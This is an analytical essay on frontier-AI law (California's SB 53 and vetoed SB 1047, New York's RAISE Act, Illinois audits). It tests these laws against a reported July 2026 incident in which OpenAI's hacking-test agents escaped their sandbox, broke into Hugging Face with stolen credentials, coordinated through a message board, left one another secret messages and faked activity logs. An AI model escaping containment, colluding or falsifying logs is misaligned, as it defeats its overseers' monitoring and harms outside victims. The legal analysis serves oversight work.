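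The changes around January 2026 look more like this kind of separation than a simple retreat from promises. Anthropic separated its legal framework from its voluntary policy shortly before the law took effect, and OpenAI made a similar split in May, three months after the Codex allegation. OpenAI's legal framework omits the disputed promise about internal deployment. It refers to "appropriate" mitigations and covers internal use only "in some cases". But OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, so the Attorney General could argue that the older promises still apply.

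Other changes are evidence against this argument. xAI published its numerical limits two days before SB 53 took effect, when it should have been deleting them if the argument were right, although it had dropped them by June. Anthropic's legal framework covers cyberattacks, for which its voluntary policy has no threshold. In February, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, but that promise was in the voluntary policy, so fear of an SB 53 penalty is a poor explanation for the change and competition is a better one.

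A developer with a vague framework can still act cautiously. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, which probably cost it far more than any SB 53 fine would. But the state cannot enforce a precaution that a company takes without promising it, and OpenAI was free to resume whenever it chose.

The evidence comes from a handful of companies that were also responding to European rules and rapidly improving models, so it can't prove that SB 53 caused any particular change. It does suggest that raising the fine alone would give companies more reason to keep the promises in their legal frameworks, but also more reason to put demanding promises elsewhere. A minimum standard for what a framework must promise would remove much of the incentive to put them elsewhere, because a company could not avoid the minimum by rewording its framework.

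## The duty of care and shutdown requirement in the vetoed SB 1047

California came close to enacting such a minimum a year before SB 53. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of one, and to be able to shut their models down. The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day. Newsom vetoed it a month later, so no court has interpreted it.

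SB 1047 would have applied to a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations, the figure SB 53 later adopted, and if that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It would also have applied to a new version of such a model made by fine-tuning it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The developer's revenue made no difference, so a start-up that spent $150 million of its investors' money training a covered model would have had the same duties as Google.

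The bill was meant to prevent *critical harm*, which covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
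- other grave harm to public safety of comparable severity.

The last category is open-ended, and SB 53 has no equivalent. A court applying SB 1047 might therefore have counted the bridge collapse from the earlier example, which falls outside SB 53.

### Reasonable care and who judges it

*Reasonable care* is the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Courts apply this standard to drivers, shopkeepers and builders, and legislators borrowed it for AI developers without defining it further. A developer would first have judged for itself which tests and safeguards reasonable care required. If the Attorney General sued, a court would have decided whether the developer's choices met the standard.

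Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol's protections, if they worked, had to amount to reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Before releasing the model or putting it to ordinary use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause such harm. The developer then had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards and, as far as reasonably possible, to ensure that people could trace the model's actions to the model.

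Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. the quality of its protocol;
2. how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
3. how the protocol, both as written and as carried out, measured up against those of other companies with similarly powerful models;
4. how well and how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

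The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive". No single one settled the case, and a court could consider other things too.

Under the thin framework described earlier, a company's chief executive reads a one-page summary and decides whether to release a model. If the company keeps every promise in that framework, it does nearly all that SB 53 requires. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have challenged the promises themselves, arguing that the plan was poor, that other developers tested far more thoroughly, and that a one-page summary was weak evidence of rigour. A court could have found the company careless even though it had kept every promise.

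The comparison with peers was the factor most open to abuse. If every large developer had weakened its protocol in the same year, each could have cited the others' protocols in its defense. A court could still have found them all careless, but judges would probably have hesitated because most experts in the field work for the companies. A developer well ahead of the rest would have had no real peers for comparison. Still, the factor would have given companies a reason to keep up with the best protocol in the industry, and outside scores like those of Stelling and colleagues would have become evidence in court.

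### The ban on unreasonable risk

Section 22603(c) went further than the duty of care by barring a developer from using or releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. The ban applied regardless of what the developer's protocol allowed.

The exception covered purposes "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, or to compliance with state or federal law. A developer could therefore have trained a dangerous model and tested it to find out how dangerous it was. The word "exclusively" would have prevented a company from classifying ordinary office use as evaluation, and "reasonable" suggests that a test without basic precautions would not have qualified.

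This covers much of what SB 53 leaves open about internal use. In the Monday-to-Friday example, managers want staff to use a new model for most of their coding on Wednesday, two days before its release. SB 1047 would have required the company to finish its assessment and install its safeguards first, and would have banned this use if the remaining risk was unreasonable. The exception covered the training of "the covered model", which most naturally means the model in use and not its successor, so the company probably could not have relied on it by arguing that the staff were writing code to train the next model.

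The ban did not mention care or knowledge. A developer that tested diligently but missed a danger nobody had foreseen would have satisfied the duty of care. It might still have broken the ban by releasing the model, because the ban concerned the model's risk and not the developer's conduct. A court could have narrowed the ban by considering only risks that a reasonable developer would have noticed. The bill did not define "unreasonable risk", so it is hard to know how much a court would have narrowed it.

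### Full shutdown

SB 1047 defined a *full shutdown* as the cessation of operation of all of the following:

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model controlled by a developer;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

A *derivative* could be an exact copy, a copy modified without fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned with too little computing power to make it a new covered model. The last definition seems to contain a drafting error, because it included only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. Customers usually spend far less, so on a literal reading the shutdown might not have covered some of the versions a developer runs for them.

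Before training a model, the developer would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly". In practice, it would have needed to know where every copy was running and who could stop it. When shutting down a model, it would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, since a hospital or an electricity company might depend on the model.

SB 1047 did not specify when a developer had to use its ability to shut down a model. The developer chose the conditions but had to describe them in detail in its protocol. It could have promised to shut down a model only after a critical harm had occurred. That would have met the requirement to describe the conditions, but such a poor protocol would have counted against the developer in court.

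The release ban would probably have continued to apply after release, since it prohibited making a model available while the risk was unreasonable and its wording was not limited to the day of release. A developer that discovered such a risk six months later would have had to withdraw the model from the public, though not to stop training it. The Attorney General could also have asked a judge to order a shutdown, and the developer could not have argued that it had no way to carry one out.

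The bill's definition of shutdown covered only copies that the developer controlled, so the developer did not have to be able to stop a model that people had downloaded to their own computers or that a thief had taken. The requirement would therefore have been most useful for models that a company runs on its own servers and least useful against a copy that had escaped.

SB 1047 would also have applied a shutdown requirement to companies that operated large computing clusters. If a customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. It would also have had to identify such customers and ask what they intended to do. A cluster qualified if it could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes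 about 12 days.

### Records, audits and signed statements

A court can judge a developer's care only if it knows what the developer did, and much of SB 1047 was meant to create that evidence.

SB 1047 would have required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to easily tell whether the developer had followed them. A protocol too ambiguous to check would have broken the law, which would have removed much of the advantage of making vague promises. OpenAI relied on such vagueness in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, when it defended itself by calling its own wording ambiguous.

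SB 1047 would also have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep these records for as long as the model was available plus five years. Developers would not have had to publish the records, so the public could not have rerun the tests, but an auditor or expert witness might have. An outsider with the records could have caught tricks such as asking each question only once.

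From 1 January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and would have reported on compliance, any breaches, and whether the senior staff responsible for safety had real authority. The developer would have had to publish the report with redactions and give the Attorney General the full version on request. The audit would have covered the whole of section 22603, including the duty of care, so the auditor would have had to consider whether the developer's plan was good enough as well as whether the developer had followed it.

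The bill would also have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance each year and within 30 days of a model's first release or ordinary use. In it, the executive would have had to assess what critical harms the model might cause and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. The executive would also have had to explain how they had checked compliance. Having signed the statement, they would have found it hard to deny later that they knew about the risks.

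SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue guidance, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on preventing unreasonable risks. The guidance would have included more specific components of developers' duties, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve it. The board's nine members would have included specialists in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and one representative each from the AI industry and the open-source community. Developers would have had to consider the guidance but not follow it, though the agency's rules for audits would have been binding.

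### What the Attorney General could have sought

The bill would have capped civil penalties at 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. For a $100 million training run, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

But these penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its yearly audit without any of these results would have owed no civil penalty. SB 53 is stricter in this respect because its penalties do not depend on harm.

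SB 1047 would have dealt with violations that had not yet caused harm mainly through injunctions. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order an audit, require a safeguard or stop a release. Keeping a major model off the market for a month would have cost a developer much more than a $1 million fine.

The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, which California courts award for malice, oppression or fraud. Developers could not have passed this liability on to customers by contract. If a group of companies had structured itself to avoid liability unreasonably, a court could have held its members jointly responsible.

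### Developers would still have chosen the tests

Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to identify its own testing procedure, just as it must describe its own approach under SB 53. The bill set thresholds for computing power, training cost and damage, but none for what a model can do. It required no particular test of biological knowledge or hacking skill, set no pass mark, and did not define how much help to a novice would be too much.

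SB 1047 would have added a standard outside the developer's control, which a court could have used to find the developer's choice inadequate. Suppose a company tests its model for biological weapons risks only with multiple-choice questions. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can ask whether the company described this approach accurately and followed it. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General call a virologist to testify that no careful developer would rely on such a test.

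| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | None in the bill; the developer assesses whether the model can cause critical harm | None in the law; the developer describes its approach to setting its own |
| Tests | The developer chooses them with reasonable care and keeps records that others can replicate | The developer chooses them and publishes a summary of the results |
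| Mitigations | Reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards | Whatever the framework promises |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable; the ban also covers most internal use | Allowed, unless the framework rules it out |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to carry one out before training starts, and describes when it would do so | No requirement |
| Audit | Independent, every year from 2026 | No requirement |
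| Remedies | Injunctions and damages; after harm or an imminent threat, penalties of up to 10% and then 30% of the cost of training compute | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm; no injunctions over frameworks in the act itself |

### An uncertain standard

A developer reading SB 1047 in 2024 could not have known how much testing was enough. Courts have spent a century deciding what reasonable care means for drivers, but none had decided what it means for a model that might help someone make a weapon. Judges would have had to weigh small probabilities of enormous harm, often before any harm had occurred and while experts disagreed.

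Defenders of the bill can reply that courts have applied the same standard to new technologies before, and that a list of fixed tests would soon have gone out of date. Developers could also see from the four factors what to work on. This defense is stronger for the long run than for the early years, because penalties could have begun in January 2026 and the state's first guidance was not due until January 2027. SB 53 is more predictable, largely because each developer writes the rule that a court will apply to that developer.

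Earlier drafts of SB 1047 required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. After AI companies objected, legislators changed this to "reasonable care" in August 2024. The earlier standard would have required a developer to show that its model was safe enough. Under the new one, a developer could meet the duty by taking sensible precautions, even if the science did not allow a confident conclusion about the model's safety. The concession was real but smaller than it seems, because the final text kept the release ban, which still depended on the risk from the model.

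### Open-weight models

Some developers publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download and modify them. Critics feared that SB 1047 would end this practice for the most powerful models, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied or stop them from removing the model's safeguards.

The shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled. Someone who spent enough on fine-tuning to create a new covered model would have become its developer and taken on the duties for it. The bill covered harm only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled it.

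The ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk would have been a greater obstacle for open-weight developers. A developer would have had to assess the risks from later modifications to its model, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. If a model was safe only because it refused dangerous requests, and a user could cheaply train it to stop refusing, publishing its weights might have posed an unreasonable risk even though selling access to it did not. SB 1047 would therefore have been harder on open-weight developers than on others. But this is a reasonable consequence of a rule about risk, because their safeguards are easier to remove and their releases can't be undone. They could still have published models that would be harmless even without safeguards.

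### Caution and cost

The bill might also have made companies too cautious. A developer that feared a lawsuit could have delayed a useful medical model or released it only to large customers. Small companies and universities that build on other developers' models would then have lost access to some of them, even though the bill placed no duties on them.

The $100 million threshold addresses only part of this objection. It would have excluded nearly all academic research and most start-ups, and a yearly audit would have cost little for a company that could afford such a training run. But it would not have helped people who lost access to a model because its developer withheld it. How much they would have lost depends on how often developers would have withheld safe models, which nobody can measure because the bill never took effect.

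Liability can also discourage candour. The Attorney General could have used an executive's signed statement that the protocol might not be enough as evidence in court, so a company might have investigated less in order to have less to admit. Legislators partly guarded against this by making the rigour of a developer's investigation and documentation one of the four factors, so a lack of documentation would also have counted against the developer.

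### Newsom's reasons for the veto

According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, Newsom was concerned that SB 1047 was too broad and not appropriately risk based. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), other critics argued that a computing threshold would miss capable models that needed less training.

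A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold, so the criticism of the threshold, though fair, does not explain the difference between the two bills. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold every year without waiting for the legislature.

His complaint that SB 1047 was not based on risk is weaker. A model's size determined whether its developer had duties, but the care required depended on the harm the model could do. A developer whose large model could do little damage would have needed few safeguards, though it would still have had to write a protocol and pay for an audit.

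A better defence of the veto is that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light. A company wrongly covered by SB 53 has to publish some documents, whereas one wrongly covered by SB 1047 would have faced audits, injunctions and possibly a ban on its product. This justifies a better threshold, or lighter duties until the state can find one, but it does not justify letting developers judge for themselves whether they have been careful enough.

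### New York's release ban

The Carnegie Endowment compared bills from California, New York and Michigan and found that, after the veto, state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency. New York's legislators nevertheless kept the most important part of SB 1047 in the first version of their bill. They passed that version on 12 June 2025, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2025).

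The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if deployment "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included a developer's own use of a model, except use for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. Developers also had to install appropriate safeguards and keep records detailed enough for others to replicate their tests.

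New York's bill set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047's for a $100 million training run. It did not require any harm to have occurred, and it also allowed injunctions. It had no shutdown or audit requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the original proposal required outside auditors, but that legislators removed this requirement in an earlier amendment.

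Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it. City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, which legislative leaders strengthened somewhat. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

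In the amendments, the New York State Legislature repealed and replaced the first text. The new text drops the release ban, the duty to install safeguards, the replicable test records and the injunctions. It lowers the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It specifies which documents a developer must publish but no longer requires any level of safety.

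New York's law is still stronger than California's in some respects. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten matters in its framework, and it must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Department of Financial Services can also make rules to implement the law. MultiState notes that the department may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so the department could ask for details that a short summary leaves out. A rule banning a release would be much harder to justify under a law whose purpose is transparency.

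Some legislators want to restore outside checks. A 2026 bill in the New York State Legislature would require each large developer to hire a third party every year to verify that it follows its own framework. The developer would still write the standards that the third party checks.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

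The auditor must have access to expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report. A developer that does not have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

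Finding auditors may be difficult. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits or not be independent enough. The delay until 2028 gives both groups time to prepare.

The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and disclosure requirements. Illinois copied California's wording for the framework, which describes how the developer "approaches" the same ten matters. An auditor of the company with the thin framework would confirm that the chief executive had read the one-page summary, but would have no legal standard for calling that inadequate. The audit is more useful for finding commitments the developer has broken. The auditor must also assess internal controls,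 including whether the people responsible for safety have real authority. That assessment could embarrass a company whose safety officer has no such authority.

Illinois has no release ban, no duty of care and no shutdown requirement, so all three states lack the provisions that divided SB 1047's supporters from its opponents. The states differ in their reporting deadlines and audit rules, but comparing them cannot show whether a duty of care would work, even though *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the states as laboratories trying a variety of approaches.

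*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends the states' choice of mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a good argument against a statute that lists benchmarks, but SB 1047 instead required developers to take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable care changes as developers learn more about the risks and how to reduce them, so a court could have expected more of a developer in 2026 than in 2024 without any change to the statute.

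## The July 2026 OpenAI intrusion tested against both bills and general law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task with little human direction.) The intrusion is a hard case for both California bills because a developer lost control of its models, which attacked an outside company, but nobody was hurt and the known damage was small.

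KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, so it could measure how well they hacked, and confined them to an isolated environment. The agents reached the internet, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and used stolen credentials to get in. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack a real company.

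About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's later complaint, reports roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI announced its own part on 21 July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing material. OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

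OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access for an outside review. They found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but little evidence of whether OpenAI was careful.

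Many of the claims about OpenAI's own conduct come from the complaint that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in November, and no court has tested them. Bonta's office alleges that for weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

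### Whether OpenAI had to report it

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of OES said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He was clearly right about three of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
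| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack is on the statute's list of conduct, but the known harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Open to argument |

The deception category requires no injury. KQED overlooked this category when it reported that developers must tell the state only about incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. The category's exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception itself. The exception is narrower than KQED reported when it said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

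Faking activity logs is deception if OpenAI's staff or its monitoring software relied on them, but escaping through a software flaw is not. The secret messages are weaker evidence of deception, since agents can communicate privately without misleading anyone.

The clause concerns deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test without safety filters was bound to elicit some deception too, because skilled hackers cover their tracks. That would be a good answer if the agents had deceived only the practice target. A company that sets out to provoke deception of itself would be watching for it, but OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim.

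OES has a stronger argument on the last requirement, that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and they took little. But hundreds of them had worked together to attack a real company without their developer noticing. If they had decided that the answers were in a hospital's network, the damage could have been much greater. The clause concerns what the behaviour shows about the risk of a catastrophe, so the small amount of actual damage does not settle whether the requirement is met.

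OES could also point out that legislators chose to make loss of control reportable only when it injures someone, a limit that would mean little if any escape with a few altered logs counted as deception. But many escapes would still fall outside the deception clause because the model misled nobody.

OES's reading is defensible, but if the faked logs misled OpenAI's monitoring, SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August. OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it does not answer the question about deception. A court might give OES's view some weight, but would have to interpret the statute for itself.

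The state would have learned little more from a report in July than from the news, because both companies disclosed the intrusion within days. A duty to report would have mattered more for unannounced incidents. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which Mission Local notes SB 53 did not cover either. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

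### What the framework duties reached

SB 53 applied to the test itself. A framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This requirement has no exception for evaluation, unlike the statute's definition of "deploy". OpenAI therefore had to have an approach to this risk and follow it.

The requirements of that approach are less clear. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to run the continuous, robust monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI has acknowledged gaps in its monitoring. But by July its framework under California law was the Frontier Governance Framework, so the Attorney General would have to show that the older promise still applied. This would be less of an obstacle for failures in early or mid-May, before OpenAI published the newer framework.

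SB 53's ban on misleading statements could also apply. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. If that assurance was materially false and concerned OpenAI's management of catastrophic risk, OpenAI may have broken the law, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Both routes depend on what OpenAI had chosen to say. A company with the thin framework from the earlier example, in which managers discuss internal use at a quarterly meeting, could have run the same test with the same gaps. If the managers had met on time and told the public nothing untrue, the intrusion would not have breached the company's framework.

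### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

In 2024, eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". Senator Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress by the summer of 2026, told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the OpenAI incident because there were several ways to trigger it. He was probably right that its reporting requirements would have applied, but it is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack.

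SB 1047 would have required a developer to report an AI safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Its definition covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in certain ways, including a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The July intrusion fits both descriptions well, because OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack Hugging Face and its isolated environment failed to contain them.

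OpenAI could still have argued that an intrusion into five datasets did not increase the risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. The same difficulty exists under SB 53, but the state would have had fewer other points to prove, because it would not have needed to show deception and the definition contained no exception for evaluations.

The deadline might have mattered more than the definition. The 72 hours would have begun once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. If the irregular activity OpenAI noticed in May met that test, the Attorney General would have heard about it weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The outside review did not cover May, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it did.

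#### Care during an evaluation

Several of SB 1047's strictest provisions would not have applied to a genuine test. The bill exempted use exclusively related to training or "reasonable evaluation" from its release ban, its duty to install safeguards against critical harm, and its duty to make a model's actions traceable. Without that exemption, the traceability duty might have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker.

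The state could have argued that the evaluation was not "reasonable." Testing hacking ability without safety filters makes sense, but it makes isolating the test more important. If a court found that the environment was too weak to contain agents like these, or that OpenAI should have been monitoring them, the evaluation would not have been reasonable and the exemption would not have applied. The Attorney General would still have had to prove an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been easier to argue after July than before.

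The duties that began before training had no exemption for tests. One required reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorised access to a model and misuse of it. Legislators seem to have been thinking mainly of thieves and spies, so this duty is an awkward fit for a model that breaks out by itself. The duty to write and follow a protocol that amounted to reasonable care fits better. A court could have asked whether a careful developer would have tested hacking agents this way, regardless of what OpenAI's own documents allowed.

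OpenAI might also have owed penalties under SB 1047. The bill generally let the state collect them only after actual harm, which included theft and harm to property. The stolen credentials and the five datasets might have qualified if the state could show that a violation had caused the loss.

#### Prevention and discovery

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have required companies to take additional measures against loss of control and let the state start setting up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated very roughly that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by two years.

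An audit could have prevented the attack if the auditor had noticed the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and the company had closed them in time. But the yearly audits would have begun only in January 2026, so the first report might have come after July. The duty to be able to shut models down would also have done little to prevent the attack. OpenAI controlled the computers the agents ran on, so it could presumably have stopped them, but by its own account it did not know they needed to be stopped.

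The best chance to prevent the intrusion was in May. An early report could have led the Attorney General to ask questions, and he could have asked a court to halt the tests until OpenAI improved its isolation. That would have required OpenAI to recognise the warning signs, and the state to understand them and act within about two months. Fear of a lawsuit might also have made OpenAI more careful from the start. There is some reason to doubt this, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their own models, so the weakness was not peculiar to OpenAI. SB 1047 would have made the intrusion much easier to investigate afterwards, because OpenAI would have had to keep detailed records of its tests and could not have decided alone what an auditor might examine.

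### Negligence and the published framework

California's ordinary negligence law already makes people and companies, including AI developers, responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. SB 53 leaves this law in place, so a developer that complies with SB 53 can still lose a negligence case. This matters most for a company whose framework contains few commitments.

Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff for the July intrusion. It would have to prove four things:

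- OpenAI owed it a duty of care;
- OpenAI breached that duty by acting less carefully than a reasonable developer would have;
- the breach caused the intrusion;
- the intrusion caused a kind of loss for which negligence law gives compensation.

It looks fairly easy to show that the danger was foreseeable, since OpenAI's own policies describe models that attack other systems or get around the company's controls.

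A framework is most useful as evidence of breach. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, California's Supreme Court accepted an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care requires. Hugging Face could likewise use OpenAI's promises of monitoring to argue that OpenAI thought monitoring necessary but left gaps in it. Breaking those promises would not automatically be negligent, because a jury could decide that OpenAI had promised more than reasonable care requires.

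OpenAI could also use a framework in its defence. Following a demanding plan that compared well with its competitors' plans would suggest that it had been careful. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless. A company that kept every promise in the thin framework would gain little from showing this, because the jury would see how little the promises required.

Breaking SB 53 might help a plaintiff more directly. California presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a statute and causes the kind of harm the legislature wanted to prevent, to someone it wanted to protect. A plaintiff could argue that a developer meets this test by ignoring its framework. But legislators wrote SB 53 to address catastrophes, and a court might well conclude that a break-in affecting five datasets was not the kind of harm they wanted to prevent.

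California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, would bar OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that it took reasonable care, or that better monitoring would not have caught the agents in time.

Causation would be difficult to prove from public evidence. Hugging Face would need to know what OpenAI saw in May and June, who saw it, and what they could have done. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine most of these questions, so Hugging Face would have to obtain OpenAI's internal documents through the lawsuit. California law would not let it use OpenAI's later improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

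The kind of loss Hugging Face suffered may be the greatest obstacle to a negligence claim. In 2019, California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a large gas leak recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. If Hugging Face lost only money and staff time responding to the attack, OpenAI would cite that decision. Hugging Face would then have to show damage to its systems or data, or persuade the court to make an exception.

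Negligence law therefore supplies the standard that SB 53 lacks, but usually only after an accident, and only for a victim whose type of loss the law compensates. It would do nothing about a dangerous test that happened to cause no harm.

### The Attorney General's suit

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The state can sue under either law without having suffered a loss.

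The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and broke its own internal policies. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that the machines went rogue. It also describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government health databases and critical systems at OpenAI itself, where agents gained administrator-level access.

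According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, by the state's count, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. An admission to investigators is stronger evidence than an ordinary allegation, but "lost control" could cover anything from a brief, harmless escape to another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. The state says that OpenAI refused to provide details of every incident it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that the state instead received public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders.

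#### What each claim requires

To show that a practice was fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to prove only that it was likely to deceive the public. The state need not prove that OpenAI intended to deceive, and sincerity is not a defence, although it can be under SB 53. The law also bans "unfair" practices, and a judge can apply that ban to a practice that breaks no promise and violates no other statute, though courts disagree about what "unfair" means.

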